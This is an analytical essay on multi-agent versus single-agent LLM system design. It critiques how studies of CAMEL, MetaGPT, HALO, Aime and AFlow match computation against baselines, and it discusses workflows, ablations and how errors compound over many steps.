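Li and colleagues compared CAMEL's solutions to 100 tasks with single answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model that also played both of CAMEL's roles. People cast 453 votes on which solution was better. CAMEL won 76.3% of them and the single answer won 10.4%, while the rest favored neither. GPT-4, used as a second judge, also preferred CAMEL.

GPT-4 summarised each CAMEL conversation into one finished solution, and the voters compared only that summary with the single answer. GPT-4 was much stronger than GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it could have corrected mistakes or filled gaps while it summarised, and the single answer got no such help. Having GPT-4 rewrite both solutions would have been fairer.

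CAMEL also had many messages to develop a solution, while the system it was compared with had one. A useful control would have been a single GPT-3.5 Turbo agent that keeps extending and revising its own answer for as long as the two agents talk. We know that people preferred the output of CAMEL's whole procedure, but without this control we don't know how much the stock trader and Python programmer roles contributed.

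### MetaGPT on short programs

Hong and colleagues tested MetaGPT on two standard sets of short Python problems, HumanEval (164 problems) and MBPP (427 problems). Using GPT-4 and a single attempt at each problem, MetaGPT solved 85.9% of HumanEval and 87.7% of MBPP, which were record scores at the time. For GPT-4 alone, they used OpenAI's published HumanEval score of 67%, so MetaGPT appears to improve the score by 19 percentage points.

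An appendix to the same paper suggests a much smaller improvement. Hong and colleagues ran GPT-4 on HumanEval themselves, five times in each of several set-ups. Given only the problem as a prompt, it averaged 72.4%. When they added a short script to extract the code from GPT-4's reply, the average rose to 81.2%, so many of the apparent failures came from the format of the reply rather than the program in it. Measured against 81.2%, MetaGPT's advantage is 4.7 points.

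The test-and-repair loop accounts for most of MetaGPT's lead over GPT-4 with the extraction script on HumanEval. The loop added 4.2 points there and 5.4 on MBPP. Without it, MetaGPT would have scored about 81.7% on HumanEval, half a point above GPT-4, a difference of less than one problem out of 164.

A single agent can also run tests, so the testing loop doesn't justify having several roles. However, the roles have little to do on HumanEval, because each problem already specifies the function to write and hardly needs a product manager or an architect.

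### MetaGPT on small software projects

Hong and colleagues also assembled 70 software tasks, such as simple games and data-processing tools, and used seven of them to compare MetaGPT with other systems. People rated each program's executability from 1 (it doesn't work) to 4 (flawless) and counted the manual corrections it needed. The main comparison was with ChatDev, another simulated software company, whose agents talk to one another instead of exchanging documents.

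| | ChatDev | MetaGPT without test runs | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executability (1–4) | 2.25 | 3.67 | 3.75 |
| Manual corrections | 2.5 | 2.25 | 0.83 |
| Tokens used | 19,292 | 24,613 | 31,255 |
| Running time in seconds | 762 | 503 | 541 |
| Lines of code | 77.5 | 194.6 | 251.4 |

Without the test runs, MetaGPT was already well ahead of ChatDev on executability, but the two systems were close on the number of corrections. Adding the test runs had little effect on MetaGPT's executability but made a large difference to its number of corrections.

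ChatDev also divides the work among roles, so we can't infer from its lower scores whether roles help. The comparison is more relevant to whether agents should exchange documents or talk, although the two systems' prompts also differ. MetaGPT used 62% more tokens than ChatDev. With the same token budget, ChatDev could have made another attempt or added another round of review.

Comparison with AutoGPT, an early agent that plans its own steps, would have been a better test of fixed roles against freedom, but AutoGPT scored 1, meaning complete failure, on all seven tasks. So did LangChain and AgentVerse, the other two systems in the comparison. Because the three systems are quite different, we should suspect that the set-up didn't suit them, but Hong and colleagues don't investigate this.

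MetaGPT's results depended heavily on the choice of model, and its division of labour did not make up for a weaker one. On five of the tasks, MetaGPT scored 3.8 with GPT-4, 2.8 with GPT-3.5 and 1.4 with DeepSeek Coder 33B, an open-weight model.

### Adding the roles one at a time

The most direct evidence for MetaGPT's roles comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to find out what each contributes. Hong and colleagues started with the Engineer alone and added other roles, averaging the results over two tasks:

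| Roles | Lines of code | Cost | Manual corrections | Executability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 83 | $0.915 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Engineer, Product Manager | 112 | $1.059 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| Engineer, Product Manager, Architect | 143 | $1.204 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Engineer, Product Manager, Project Manager | 205 | $1.251 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| All four | 191 | $1.385 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

With all four roles, executability rises from the lowest possible score to the highest, and the cost rises by about half. The roles seem to depend on one another. Adding the Project Manager raises executability from 2.5 to 4.0 when the Architect is present, but leaves it at 2.0 otherwise. Perhaps dividing up the work only helps once there is a proper design. But with only two tasks, a difference of 0.5 may be a single rating point on one of them.

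Each new role brings a new identity for the model to adopt, a new document and more computation. The experiment always adds all three at once, so it can't separate their effects.

Extra attempts alone probably don't explain the full team's better results. For the price of the full team, the lone Engineer could have made only one and a half attempts, and its attempts didn't work. The documents are a more likely explanation, since an engineer who receives a list of files and interfaces has less to invent. But a single agent could write the same documents itself before coding. Hong and colleagues didn't test such an agent, which would have shown whether the separate roles matter.

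The lone Engineer may also be an unfairly weak baseline. MetaGPT's Engineer is meant to work from other roles' documents, so without them it may do worse than an agent designed to work alone. The ablation therefore gives some reason to think that this Engineer needs a specification and a design, but not that a different agent has to write them.

### How to match the computation

A team and a single agent can differ in total tokens, the amount of reasoning before an answer, the number of separate attempts, tool use, running time and cost. Researchers can rarely make all of these equal. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proposes that they choose which ones to match before seeing the results. Under this proposal, anyone who claims that communication helped must compare the team with a baseline that had at least as much of the chosen resource. A baseline that did as well with the same amount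 or less is enough to reject the claim.

A single model can spend a larger budget on self-consistency, by voting over more independent answers. Suppose that K agents debate a question for T rounds. They call the model KT times, and each call costs roughly as much as one independent answer. From the second round on, each agent also reads the K − 1 messages that the others wrote in the previous round. If reading one message costs a fraction r of an answer, the whole debate costs as much as

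k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

independent answers. For five agents and three rounds, k = 15 + 40r. Comparing such a debate with one answer, or even with a vote among five, gives the debaters a large advantage in computation.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) provides a good example. Over 14 combinations of model and test, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and a debate among five agents 71.5%. But a majority vote on the five agents' opening answers, before any of them had read the others', was right 74.7% of the time. We can split the debate's improvement over a single answer into two parts:

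71.5 − 67.0 = (74.7 − 67.0) + (71.5 − 74.7)

Asking five times gained nearly 8 points (the first bracket), and the discussion then lost about 3 of them (the second). A researcher who compared the debate only with a single answer would have concluded that the discussion helped.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found a similar pattern with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Five copies of the model debated for three rounds and got 56.7% right, using about as much computation as 22 independent answers. A vote among 16 such answers got about 58% right, a difference well within the margin of error. The debate also ended with all five copies agreeing on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

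Voting doesn't work for MetaGPT's software projects, because two working programs may share almost no code. For open-ended work, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends a baseline in which the model makes several independent attempts, then uses one further call to review them all and produce the final version. Hong and colleagues didn't include this baseline.

### What nine studies found

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also reanalysed 516 multi-agent configurations from nine published studies. The multi-agent systems were on average 3.2 percentage points less accurate than one greedy answer, for which the model picks the most likely text at each step. They were 4.2 points less accurate than baselines that took several samples or had a matched budget, and did no better than those baselines in 74% of comparisons.

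These two averages come from different sets of comparisons, so the one-point gap between them doesn't measure the effect of a stronger baseline. We can measure that effect in the five studies that used both kinds of baseline. In those studies, taking several samples made the single model 3.6 points more accurate. The multi-agent systems had beaten the greedy answer in 123 comparisons, but 53 of these wins disappeared against the sampled baseline. Most of those 53 wins over the greedy answer had been small enough to be due to chance.

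The nine studies are not a representative sample. Six were designed to test claims about multi-agent systems sceptically, and one supplied 180 of the 516 configurations. The averages are good evidence that multi-agent systems often fail to beat a strong baseline, but we can't use them to estimate how often such systems help in general.

Only two of the studies matched a specific resource, and in those the combined multi-agent deficit was much smaller, at 1.2 points. Tran and Kiela's *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gave both sides the same number of thinking tokens, the units of text a model writes while reasoning, for questions that require combining several facts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculated that the multi-agent side averaged 45.4% on one test, against 45.0% for the single agent, and 32.3% against 34.1% on the other.

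The results depended more on the size of the token budget than these averages suggest. With 100 thinking tokens, or a few sentences, the multi-agent systems scored 7.7 points higher than the single agent. With 500 or more, they scored between 1.2 and 3.5 points lower. Several agents may therefore help when each has very little room to reason, but they offer no advantage once a single agent has enough.

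The other study, *Capable Language Models Can Outgrow the Benefits of Collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), limited teams and single agents to the same number of iterations. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi extracted its results for two tests that resemble MetaGPT's work more than quiz questions do. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real software bugs, teams with a central coordinator solved 50.6% of the tasks, compared with 52.2% for single agents. On Terminal-Bench, where agents work through a command line, the teams solved 27.8%, compared with 34.4% for single agents.

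Kim and colleagues also found that results depend on whether a task can be done in parallel. If a question requires information about five companies, five agents can each research one. In a sequential task, each step depends on the one before, so agents have to wait for one another and can inherit earlier mistakes. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi likewise lists parallel searching, rather than sequential planning, among the few settings where positive results cluster. Most of MetaGPT's procedure is sequential, because the design depends on the requirements and the code depends on the design.

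Kim and colleagues also report that the benefit of extra agents levels off once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. Below that level, extra agents still don't always help. On Terminal-Bench, single agents succeeded on well under 45% of tasks, and the teams did even worse.

### How much of this evidence is about roles?

Half of the comparisons with sampled or matched baselines concern debates among equals, in which every agent has the same job. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's breakdown by design is as follows:

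| Design | Comparisons | Average difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Debate among equals | 237 | −3.5 |
| Central coordinator or network of roles | 101 | −5.8 |
| Structure found by automated search | 81 | −5.9 |
| One agent revising its own work | 48 | −1.5 |
| Separate answers merged by a model | 7 | −1.7 |

Systems with a coordinator or a network of roles did worse on average than debates, so the negative result isn't confined to debate. But this is a mixed group that includes AgentVerse, which recruits its team for each task. AgentVerse was 12.5 points behind on average and 74 points behind in one comparison. Neither CAMEL nor MetaGPT is among the named systems in the nine studies, and the main average also excludes Tran and Kiela's results for designs that pass work in one direction, as MetaGPT does.

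The results closest to MetaGPT's own tests come from *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025), which tested five multi-agent systems, most of them based on debate, with four models on HumanEval and MBPP. On average, the systems scored 4.8 points below a single greedy answer on HumanEval and 8.2 points below it on MBPP. These systems discuss answers and don't produce MetaGPT's sequence of documents, so the results are only a loose guide to how MetaGPT would do.

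One result favours human-written procedures. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a multi-agent system designed by human experts beat the sampled baseline in all three of its comparisons, by 16.7 points on average. This is thin evidence because all three used the same benchmark, but no other system in the study won all of its comparisons.

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (Xu, Koesdwiady and colleagues, 2026) examined workflows rather than debates. According to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), it found that single agents with the same tools and retrieved documents often matched or beat the workflows at much lower cost. A single agent is therefore a serious alternative to a role pipeline as well as to a debate. However, the evidence against debate is stronger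 than the evidence against fixed roles because researchers have tested debate more.

### When the agents know different things

Defenders of roles can reply that most of these tests leave out the best reason for having a team. People in a company divide up work partly because they know different things, use different tools and have permission to do different things. If every agent reads the same question and has no tools, no agent can give the others a fact they lack.

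Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves this last point. Let Y be the correct answer and X the information that all agents share. If the agents' private information adds nothing about Y once X is known, no conversation between them can add anything either, because everything they write derives from X, their private information and chance. The agents may still benefit from talking, since a model doesn't draw every possible conclusion from what it reads, but that benefit comes from further computation, which a single agent could also do.

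Private reasoning can't replace communication when each agent holds information that the others need. Suppose that three agents each hold a random 0 or 1, and the question is whether the sum is odd. An agent that knows only one or two of the numbers can only guess, however long it reasons, but with all three it can answer with certainty.

Dividing the information makes communication necessary, but the agents must also communicate well. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with five copies of Llama 3.1 8B that had to choose among four candidates. All five received the same four criteria, which favoured the wrong candidate. Each also received two of six further criteria, which together favoured the right one. After a debate, the agents were right only 18.2% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Every agent mentioned all the information it had received in just 6% of cases. A single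 copy that received all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time and used about a thirtieth of the tokens.

The debate beat a vote among agents who each had part of the evidence and didn't communicate. That vote was right 1% of the time with a similar number of tokens. But when Sajjadi Mohammadabadi replaced the debating agents' messages with irrelevant ones from other questions, the agents were right 24.8% of the time, so the debate's advantage may not have come from what they told one another. Agents running on a stronger model might share their evidence more effectively, but giving one agent all the information seems better when that's possible.

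A hospital may not want the agent that answers public enquiries to read patient records, and a bank may require one agent to prepare a payment and another to approve it. Using separate agents with separate permissions here has a benefit that accuracy tests don't measure, and may be worthwhile even if a single agent with access to everything would be more accurate.

MetaGPT's roles only partly fit this argument. The Product Manager can search the web and the Engineer can run code, so each may get information the others lack. But the process starts from one short request, and a single agent could have both tools.

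Differences in information also make comparisons harder to interpret. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov draw on work by Ao and colleagues, who prove that researchers can't attribute a difference in results to how two systems are organised if the systems also differ in their access to information. A researcher who gives a team more documents or tools than the single agent may be measuring only the value of those extras.

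Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tested five ways of coordinating agents, using the same model, tools and limit on reply length for each. The agents estimated probabilities for 100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The researchers let total computation vary and reported it alongside accuracy. No difference between any two designs remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, but 100 questions may be too few to detect one.

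### Five roles on an Android phone

A more recent system gives better evidence for fixed roles than either of the 2023 papers. Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, describe software from the company Minitap that operates Android phones. They tested it on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks in 20 apps, such as adding expenses or deleting calendar events. AndroidWorld checks the phone's state after each attempt to see whether the task was done.

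Minitap divides the work among five agents. The Planner breaks the goal into subgoals, the Orchestrator tracks them, and the Contextor captures what is on the screen. The Cortex decides what to do next, and the Executor turns those decisions into taps and typing. The final version completed every task at least once in three runs, and 94.0% of tasks in all three.

Favreau and colleagues, most of whom work for Minitap, ran an ablation on an earlier version, running 90 of the tasks twice each. The full system succeeded 79.4% of the time. When they gave all five jobs to one agent but kept almost all of the supporting software, such as the check that typed text had reached the right field, success fell by 26.1 points (95% confidence interval 16.7 to 35.6) to 53.3%. A single agent without the supporting software succeeded 41.7% of the time.

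The advantage did not extend to short tasks. On MobileMiniWoB++, a set of short tasks on simple web pages, one agent with the supporting software succeeded 78.2% of the time, and the five-agent system succeeded 70.2% of the time. That difference could be due to chance, but the five-agent system cost roughly 60% more per task.

The AndroidWorld comparison is only partly compute-matched. All versions had the same limits of 30 minutes and 400 steps per task, but they didn't use them equally. The full system typically took 281 seconds and the plain single agent 137. We can estimate whether a second attempt would have closed the gap. If the one-agent version with supporting software had tried each task twice, independently, and a perfect judge had picked the better attempt, its success rate could have been at most

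1 − (1 − 0.533)² = 78.2%.

The true figure would be lower, because the agent fails some tasks every time. So two attempts would probably not have been enough to match the five agents, though three might have been.

Most of the agents didn't need a powerful model. Favreau and colleagues started with a leading model in every role. Success hardly changed when they replaced it with a much smaller one everywhere except in the Cortex, but fell to 10.0% when they gave the Cortex a small model too. So the system relied on one strong model to make the decisions, rather than on several strong models checking one another.

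Favreau and colleagues suggest that the division helps because each agent can concentrate on less information. Their analysis of failures offers only limited support for this. Of the plain single agent's 105 failures, they attributed 12 to problems with managing context, such as losing track of completed steps, and none to planning notes cluttering the record of actions. They attributed another 20 to repeating the same failed action. The one-agent version of the ablation ran with the software that detects such loops switched off, so some of the 26-point difference may be due to loop detection rather than the roles.

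## What designs lie between a fixed pipeline and a free agent?

MetaGPT's original pipeline and an agent that can run any command are near the two ends of a range. The designs between them divide the decisions differently between the designer and the model:

| Design | What the designer fixes | What the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow with a model at each step | The steps, their order and the format of each result | The content of each result, and sometimes which branch to take |
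| Workflow whose steps are agents | The steps and what each one must deliver | The actions within each step |
| Manager that creates roles | The planning cycle and the collection of tools | The subtasks, their order and the roles |
| One agent with a list of tools | The tools and a limit on the number of steps | Which tool to use next and when to finish |
| One agent that runs its own code | The computer and its permissions | Almost everything else |

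The order is approximate. A single agent with two tools has less freedom than a manager that can build new agents from a large set of tools.

### A workflow with a model at each step

A strict workflow is often a state machine, a program with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. A bug-fixing program might have the states "reproduce", "locate", "edit", "test" and "done". After a failed test, the program can return to "edit" but cannot move to "done". The model writes the edit, and the software uses the test result to choose the next state. Some designers let the model choose the next state, but only from those the rules allow.

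*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) defines a workflow as a series of nodes joined by edges. Each node is a call to a model and has four settings: the model, the prompt, the output format and the temperature, which controls how random the output is. The edges determine which node runs next. A basic graph can't easily express a condition such as "go back if the test fails", so *AFlow* represents the edges as ordinary code, which can include conditions and loops.

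### A workflow whose steps are agents

A designer can also fix the order of the steps and let an agent work freely within each one. A report-writing system might always research, then write, then check, while the research agent decides which searches to run and when it has found enough. The designer knows which handoffs will happen, but not how many actions each step will need.

*InfiAgent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser design that fixes a hierarchy of agents instead of a sequence. The top agent plans and divides the request. Specialists below it, such as a coder and a paper writer, carry out the subtasks, and agents at the bottom handle individual tools such as web search. Each agent calls the ones below it as if they were tools, which stops the agents from competing to act.

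Yu and colleagues had several systems read 80 academic papers, summarise each one and rate its relevance. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, InfiAgent covered all 80 papers in every run. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, covered between 11 and 80 papers per run with the same model, averaging 29.1.

The fixed hierarchy probably doesn't explain this difference. InfiAgent also saves its progress in files, and at each step it reads the state of those files along with its last ten actions. When Yu and colleagues replaced the files with a compressed history in the prompt, average coverage fell to 27.7, slightly below Claude Code's. Coverage measures only whether a summary contains something from the paper itself, not how good the summary is.

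### Aime: creating an agent for each subtask

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Aime*, describe a system from ByteDance that creates its roles during the run. They argue that a team with fixed roles can't adapt when a task turns out to need a skill that nobody planned for. Aime works in a cycle:

1. A planner divides the user's request into subtasks and writes them on a shared progress list.
2. It sends the next subtask to a component called the actor factory.
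3. The factory creates an agent for that subtask by selecting its tools and writing its prompt.
4. The agent chooses a tool, uses it and reads the result, repeating this until it meets the subtask's completion criteria.
5. While it works, the agent can report milestones or obstacles to the progress list. The model decides when to do so.
6. The agent delivers a final report. The planner updates the list and returns to the second step until the whole request is complete.

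Let G be the overall goal, L(t) the progress list and H(t) the outcomes so far. Each time the planner runs, it produces a new list and the next action, g:

(L(t+1), g(t+1)) = Planner(G, L(t), H(t))

If a subtask fails, the planner can add a replacement to the list and start it immediately. In a travel-planning task, an agent might report that the direct flights are full, and the planner could change the dates before another agent looks for hotels.

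Aime's factory writes a new persona for each subtask, such as an expert travel planner, but it has to choose the agent's tools from bundles that people prepared, such as one for web search and one for files. The designer's choice of tools therefore still limits the actions each agent can take. The factory also gives each agent a required output format so that software can read its reports.

On GAIA, a test of multi-step reasoning and tool use, Aime answered 77.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 71.5% for the best of three other general-purpose systems. It completed 92.3% of the tasks on live websites in WebVoyager, compared with 89.1% for the agent Browser Use. On SWE-bench Verified, a test with 500 bugs, Aime fixed 66.4% and the coding agent OpenHands fixed 65.8%, a difference of only about three bugs.

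This doesn't show whether creating roles works better than fixing them. Shi and colleagues didn't test CAMEL or MetaGPT. The closest comparison is with OWL, a multi-agent system that scored 69.1% on GAIA and whose developers include CAMEL's lead author. They don't name the model they used, and they write that the systems shared a model only "where applicable". They also report no costs and no ablation, so Aime's advantage could come from replanning, better tools or extra computation.

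### HALO: searching for a team

Hou, Tang and Wang (2025), in *HALO*, add a search to the idea of creating roles during the run:

1. Four agents take turns rewriting the user's request as a more detailed prompt.
2. A planner proposes one subtask, based on the results of any earlier ones.
3. Role-design agents create specialists for the subtask and write a system prompt for each.
4. The software tries out different sequences of specialists. One evaluating agent labels their output as a success, a failure or unfinished, and another gives it a score from 0 to 1.
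5. The software passes these results back to the earlier agents in the sequence, so that it can favour promising sequences in later attempts.
6. The planner proposes another subtask or ends the run.

This kind of search is called Monte Carlo tree search. It mostly explores branches that have scored well, but also explores some it has rarely tried.

HALO also stops early if at least 66% of the completed subtasks give the same answer. Hou and colleagues base this rule on Byzantine consensus, a theory of how a group of computers can agree when some are faulty. Tolerating p faulty computers takes at least 3p + 1 in total, so fewer than a third can be faulty. Agents that run on the same model may exceed that limit, because they may all make the same mistake. The rule also suits multiple-choice questions better than software projects, where different subtasks should produce different things.

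Hou and colleagues compared HALO with six other systems, all using GPT-4o. These are the percentages that five of them and HALO got right:

| System | Programming (HumanEval) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics (MATH) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 69.1 | 57.6 | 29.2 | 52.0 |
| CAMEL | 72.4 | 64.3 | 31.9 | 56.2 |
| Debate | 73.7 | 66.3 | 32.6 | 57.5 |
| AgentVerse | 75.2 | 67.5 | 34.4 | 59.0 |
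| ADAS | 82.4 | 72.8 | 36.9 | 64.0 |
| HALO | 95.2 | 81.6 | 58.9 | 78.6 |

HALO's average is 22.4 points above CAMEL's, but the comparison has serious problems. HALO was the only system that could run code on the programming problems. Hou and colleagues don't report how much computation each system used, and HALO's search probably calls the model many more times than a CAMEL conversation does.

The baselines also look suspiciously weak. When Zhang and colleagues called GPT-4o once per problem, without agents, it solved 93.9% of the HumanEval problems in their test set, which contained about four-fifths of the full set. That is far above CAMEL's 72.4% and almost as good as HALO. On the hardest level of MATH, Zhang and colleagues got 48.6% from single calls to the smaller GPT-4o mini. Hou and colleagues drew problems from every level, yet CAMEL with GPT-4o scored only 31.9%. Something in Hou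 and colleagues' set-up probably lowered the baseline scores.

In an ablation of HALO, removing the planner lowered the average score by 11.3 points, while removing the prompt rewriting lowered it by 5.3. Hou and colleagues didn't test HALO with fixed roles instead of generated ones, so we can't tell how much the role design contributes.

### One agent with a list of tools

The single agent in HALO's tests used ReAct ("reasoning and acting"), a 2022 method that became a standard way to build agents. Aime's agents also use it. The model writes a short thought about what to do, chooses an action and receives an observation, usually a tool's output. To find the age of a company's chief executive, the agent might reason that it needs the person's name, search for it, read the result and then search for a date of birth.

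In Shi and colleagues' notation, P is the agent's prompt, g its task and H(k) the record of actions and observations up to step k. Each step works like this:

(thought(k+1), action(k+1)) = Model(P, g, H(k))

This formula doesn't set the order of the actions. The designer can influence the order through the prompt and rule out actions by leaving tools off the list.

DSPy's *Tools, ReAct, and MCP*, part of the documentation for an open-source programming library, explains how a current version handles stopping and errors. The model ends a run by choosing a tool called "finish", just as it would choose any other tool. If it never does, a limit on the number of steps ends the run. When a tool fails, the software gives the model the error message as an observation, and the model can correct its request or try another tool. In a strict workflow, the designer would need to provide a branch for that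 error in advance.

AutoGPT, an open-source program released in March 2023, introduced many people to this kind of agent. The user gave it a goal, and the model repeatedly chose a command, such as searching the web or writing a file. The software ran each command and added the result to the next prompt. By default, AutoGPT asked the user to approve each command, but the user could turn this off.

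### One agent that writes its own commands

Even a very short tool list can allow almost anything. A copy of MetaGPT's source code on Hugging Face defines a tool called "execute" that runs code on the user's machine. The model writes the code and chooses from seven languages, including Python and two kinds of command line.

Code also lets the model combine many actions into one. An agent whose only file tool renames one file at a time needs a hundred steps to rename a hundred files, but an agent that writes code can rename them all with a short loop. The loop can also check each filename and skip those that are already correct, even if nobody built a tool for that.

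As with MetaGPT's Engineer, the designer has to enforce any limits on the computer itself, for example by making important files read-only.

### An illustration: a bug that comes from another project

An invented example shows how three of these designs can adapt and where they have to stop. An online shop gives the wrong delivery date for orders placed on 31 January. The fault is in a date library, a set of ready-made functions that another team maintains as a separate project. The shop's own code is correct.

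A workflow with a model at each step reproduces the bug and then prompts the model to choose which of the shop's files to change. The model picks the file that calls the library and adds a special case for the end of the month. If the test fails, the model can try a different edit, but if every edit fails, the program has to stop and ask a person for help. If the test passes, the shop has a workaround, but the bug is still in the library. The workflow has no step for inspecting the library, even if the model wrote in its first answer that the library caused the bug.

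In a system like Aime, a debugging agent can report that the library returns the wrong date. The planner adds a subtask to inspect the library, and the factory creates an agent with web search and file access. That agent finds the faulty line in the library's published source code. Fixing it would require submitting a correction to the other project, but none of the system's tool bundles allows this. The system can only switch the shop to an older version of the library and tell the user about the fault.

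An agent with a terminal can open the library on the shop's computer, find the fault, download the source code, write a fix and run both projects' tests. It can't apply the fix without permission to change the other project, but it can prepare the fix for the other team to review. If the user's account has permission, nothing in the design prevents the agent from changing a library that many other programs rely on.

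More freedom gets the agent closer to the cause of the bug, but the shop's owner might be happy with the workaround if they only want correct delivery dates by tomorrow.

### How developers choose

Zhang and colleagues write that people can build a workflow from what they already know about a task and improve it over time, whereas a free agent needs actions and decision processes that suit its environment. DeepWisdom's MetaGPT tutorials similarly recommend running steps in a set order when the developer knows them in advance.

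The Chinese AI company MiniMax says it uses several agents for long tasks in Agent Team, a 2026 product, because a single agent tends to stop too soon. A single agent handles quick instructions well, such as a request to polish a paragraph, but when given seven edits, it may finish three and then ask whether to continue. MiniMax blames this partly on "context anxiety", a tendency to wrap up early as the model's context fills, and partly on the high cost of training models for very long tasks.

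MiniMax's explanation helps in choosing between one agent and several, but not in deciding how much freedom to give them, because a team can follow a fixed workflow or organise its own work.

### What the MetaGPT team built next

Later papers from the MetaGPT group loosened different parts of the original design. *Data Interpreter* (Hong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) replaced the team and its fixed sequence of documents with one agent that plans and writes code. The agent divides a data-science problem into a graph of tasks, such as cleaning the data and training a predictive model, and records which tasks depend on others. It then writes code for each task, either with ready-made tools or from scratch.

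If the code fails, the model reads the error and tries again, up to a set number of attempts. If every attempt fails, it revises the plan. The software compares the old and new plans, keeps the completed tasks that come before the first difference, and continues from there. In the original MetaGPT, by contrast, the Engineer couldn't send a bad design back to the Architect.

On seven machine-learning problems, Data Interpreter scored an average of 0.95 out of 1 and cost $0.84. OpenDevin, an earlier version of OpenHands, scored 0.88 and cost $3.01. Hong, Lin and colleagues didn't compare Data Interpreter with MetaGPT's original team of agents.

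An ablation suggests that the agent benefited from having a plan. A simpler version that ran code in a ReAct loop scored 0.51 on predicting house prices and 0.17 on predicting bank customers' transactions. With a plan that the model could revise, the scores rose to 0.96 and 0.91. But the simpler version also had simpler prompts, so the plan may not account for the whole improvement.

The benefit also depended on the model. On a data-analysis test, Data Interpreter with GPT-4 got 73.6% right, slightly less than the 75.2% GPT-4 got on its own. Hong, Lin and colleagues attribute this mainly to the agent's long history, which exceeded what GPT-4 could process at once. With GPT-4o, which can process much more text, Data Interpreter got 94.9%, compared with 75.9% for the model alone.

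*A Survey on Large Language Model-based Agents for Statistics and Data Science* (2024) reports an outside trial in which Data Interpreter corrected its own code while building a breast cancer classifier. The survey also warns that Data Interpreter's many steps may waste tokens on simple requests. Developers don't have to use it for everything, since the MetaGPT package can also run the original simulated software company.

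AFlow loosens a different constraint: a model designs the workflow, but the finished workflow then runs without changing. The developer supplies example problems and a way to score the answers. Another model then searches for a good workflow:

1. It starts from a nearly empty workflow and tests it on the examples.
2. The software selects one of the best workflows so far or the original one.
3. The model changes a prompt or the code that connects the nodes. It can also add a ready-made operation, such as reviewing an answer or combining several answers.
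4. The software runs the new workflow five times on the examples and records whether the change helped.
5. The search repeats from the second step until the scores stop improving or it reaches a limit, which was 20 rounds in the experiments.

To avoid getting stuck on one idea, the software doesn't always pick the workflow with the highest score. With n candidates, it selects candidate i, which has score s(i), with probability

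P(i) = 0.2/n + 0.8 × exp(0.4(s(i) − s_max)) / Σ exp(0.4(s(j) − s_max)),

where s_max is the highest score and the sum runs over all candidates j. With scores of 90, 88 and 80%, the probabilities are about 61%, 31% and 8%.

The search can also make a workflow worse. In one round on school mathematics problems, it added a review step that changed correct answers without further reasoning, and accuracy fell. AFlow records the changes it has tried, so the model can avoid repeating one like this.

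Across six benchmarks, AFlow's workflows averaged 80.3% with GPT-4o mini, compared with 72.8% for a single call to the model. The best hand-designed method, a vote among five answers, averaged 76.0%. Zhang and colleagues report a 5.7% improvement over hand-designed methods, which is a relative figure equivalent to 4.3 percentage points.

The workflows also depend on the model they were designed for. GPT-4o mini solved 90.8% of the HumanEval problems with a workflow that AFlow had found using DeepSeek-V2.5, and 94.7% with one found using GPT-4o mini itself. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports a cost of about $44 for one search, so AFlow makes most sense for tasks that will recur many times.

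Shi and colleagues object that AFlow finishes its design before the real task begins, so the workflow can't adapt to unexpected events. *HierFlow* (2026) does this kind of search during the run. For each subtask, it starts with a direct answer, tries out small workflows and keeps the one that scores best. It also uses the results to revise the overall plan.

MGX (MetaGPT X), a commercial product that DeepWisdom launched in February 2025, keeps the fixed roles but loosens the order in which they work. DeepWisdom's *What is MGX* lists a team leader, a product manager, an architect, an engineer and a data analyst. According to the launch announcement on Product Hunt, the team leader coordinates the tasks.

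Users can also bypass the team by addressing the engineer directly, which the makers recommend for simpler work in a reply to a customer on Product Hunt. They add that after a mistake, going back to an earlier version often uses fewer tokens than asking the agents to fix it. DeepWisdom moved from MGX to Atoms in January 2026. According to KrASIA's *From MetaGPT to Atoms, DeepWisdom leads China's push into vibe coding*, the company's multi-agent design still assigns roles such as researcher, product manager and engineer, which follow structured workflows.

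## When does splitting a long task into fixed steps make it more reliable?

A fixed workflow lets a designer check each piece of work before the next agent uses it, but every extra handoff can lose information. Which effect is larger depends on how often single steps fail, how good the checks are and how much each agent needs to know about earlier steps.

### How errors build up

Suppose that a task has n steps, that each succeeds with probability p independently of the others, and that one failure spoils the result. The whole task then succeeds with probability

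p^n.

This is the formula for repeated runs, applied to the steps within one run. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) gives examples. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes 90.4% of ten-step tasks, 36.6% of 100-step tasks and 0.004% of 1,000-step tasks. At 99.9% per step, it completes 90.5% of 100-step tasks.

Now add a check after each step that catches a faulty result with probability d and lets the agent try once more. A step succeeds if the first attempt is right, or if the attempt fails, the check catches it and the retry works:

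p + (1 − p)dp.

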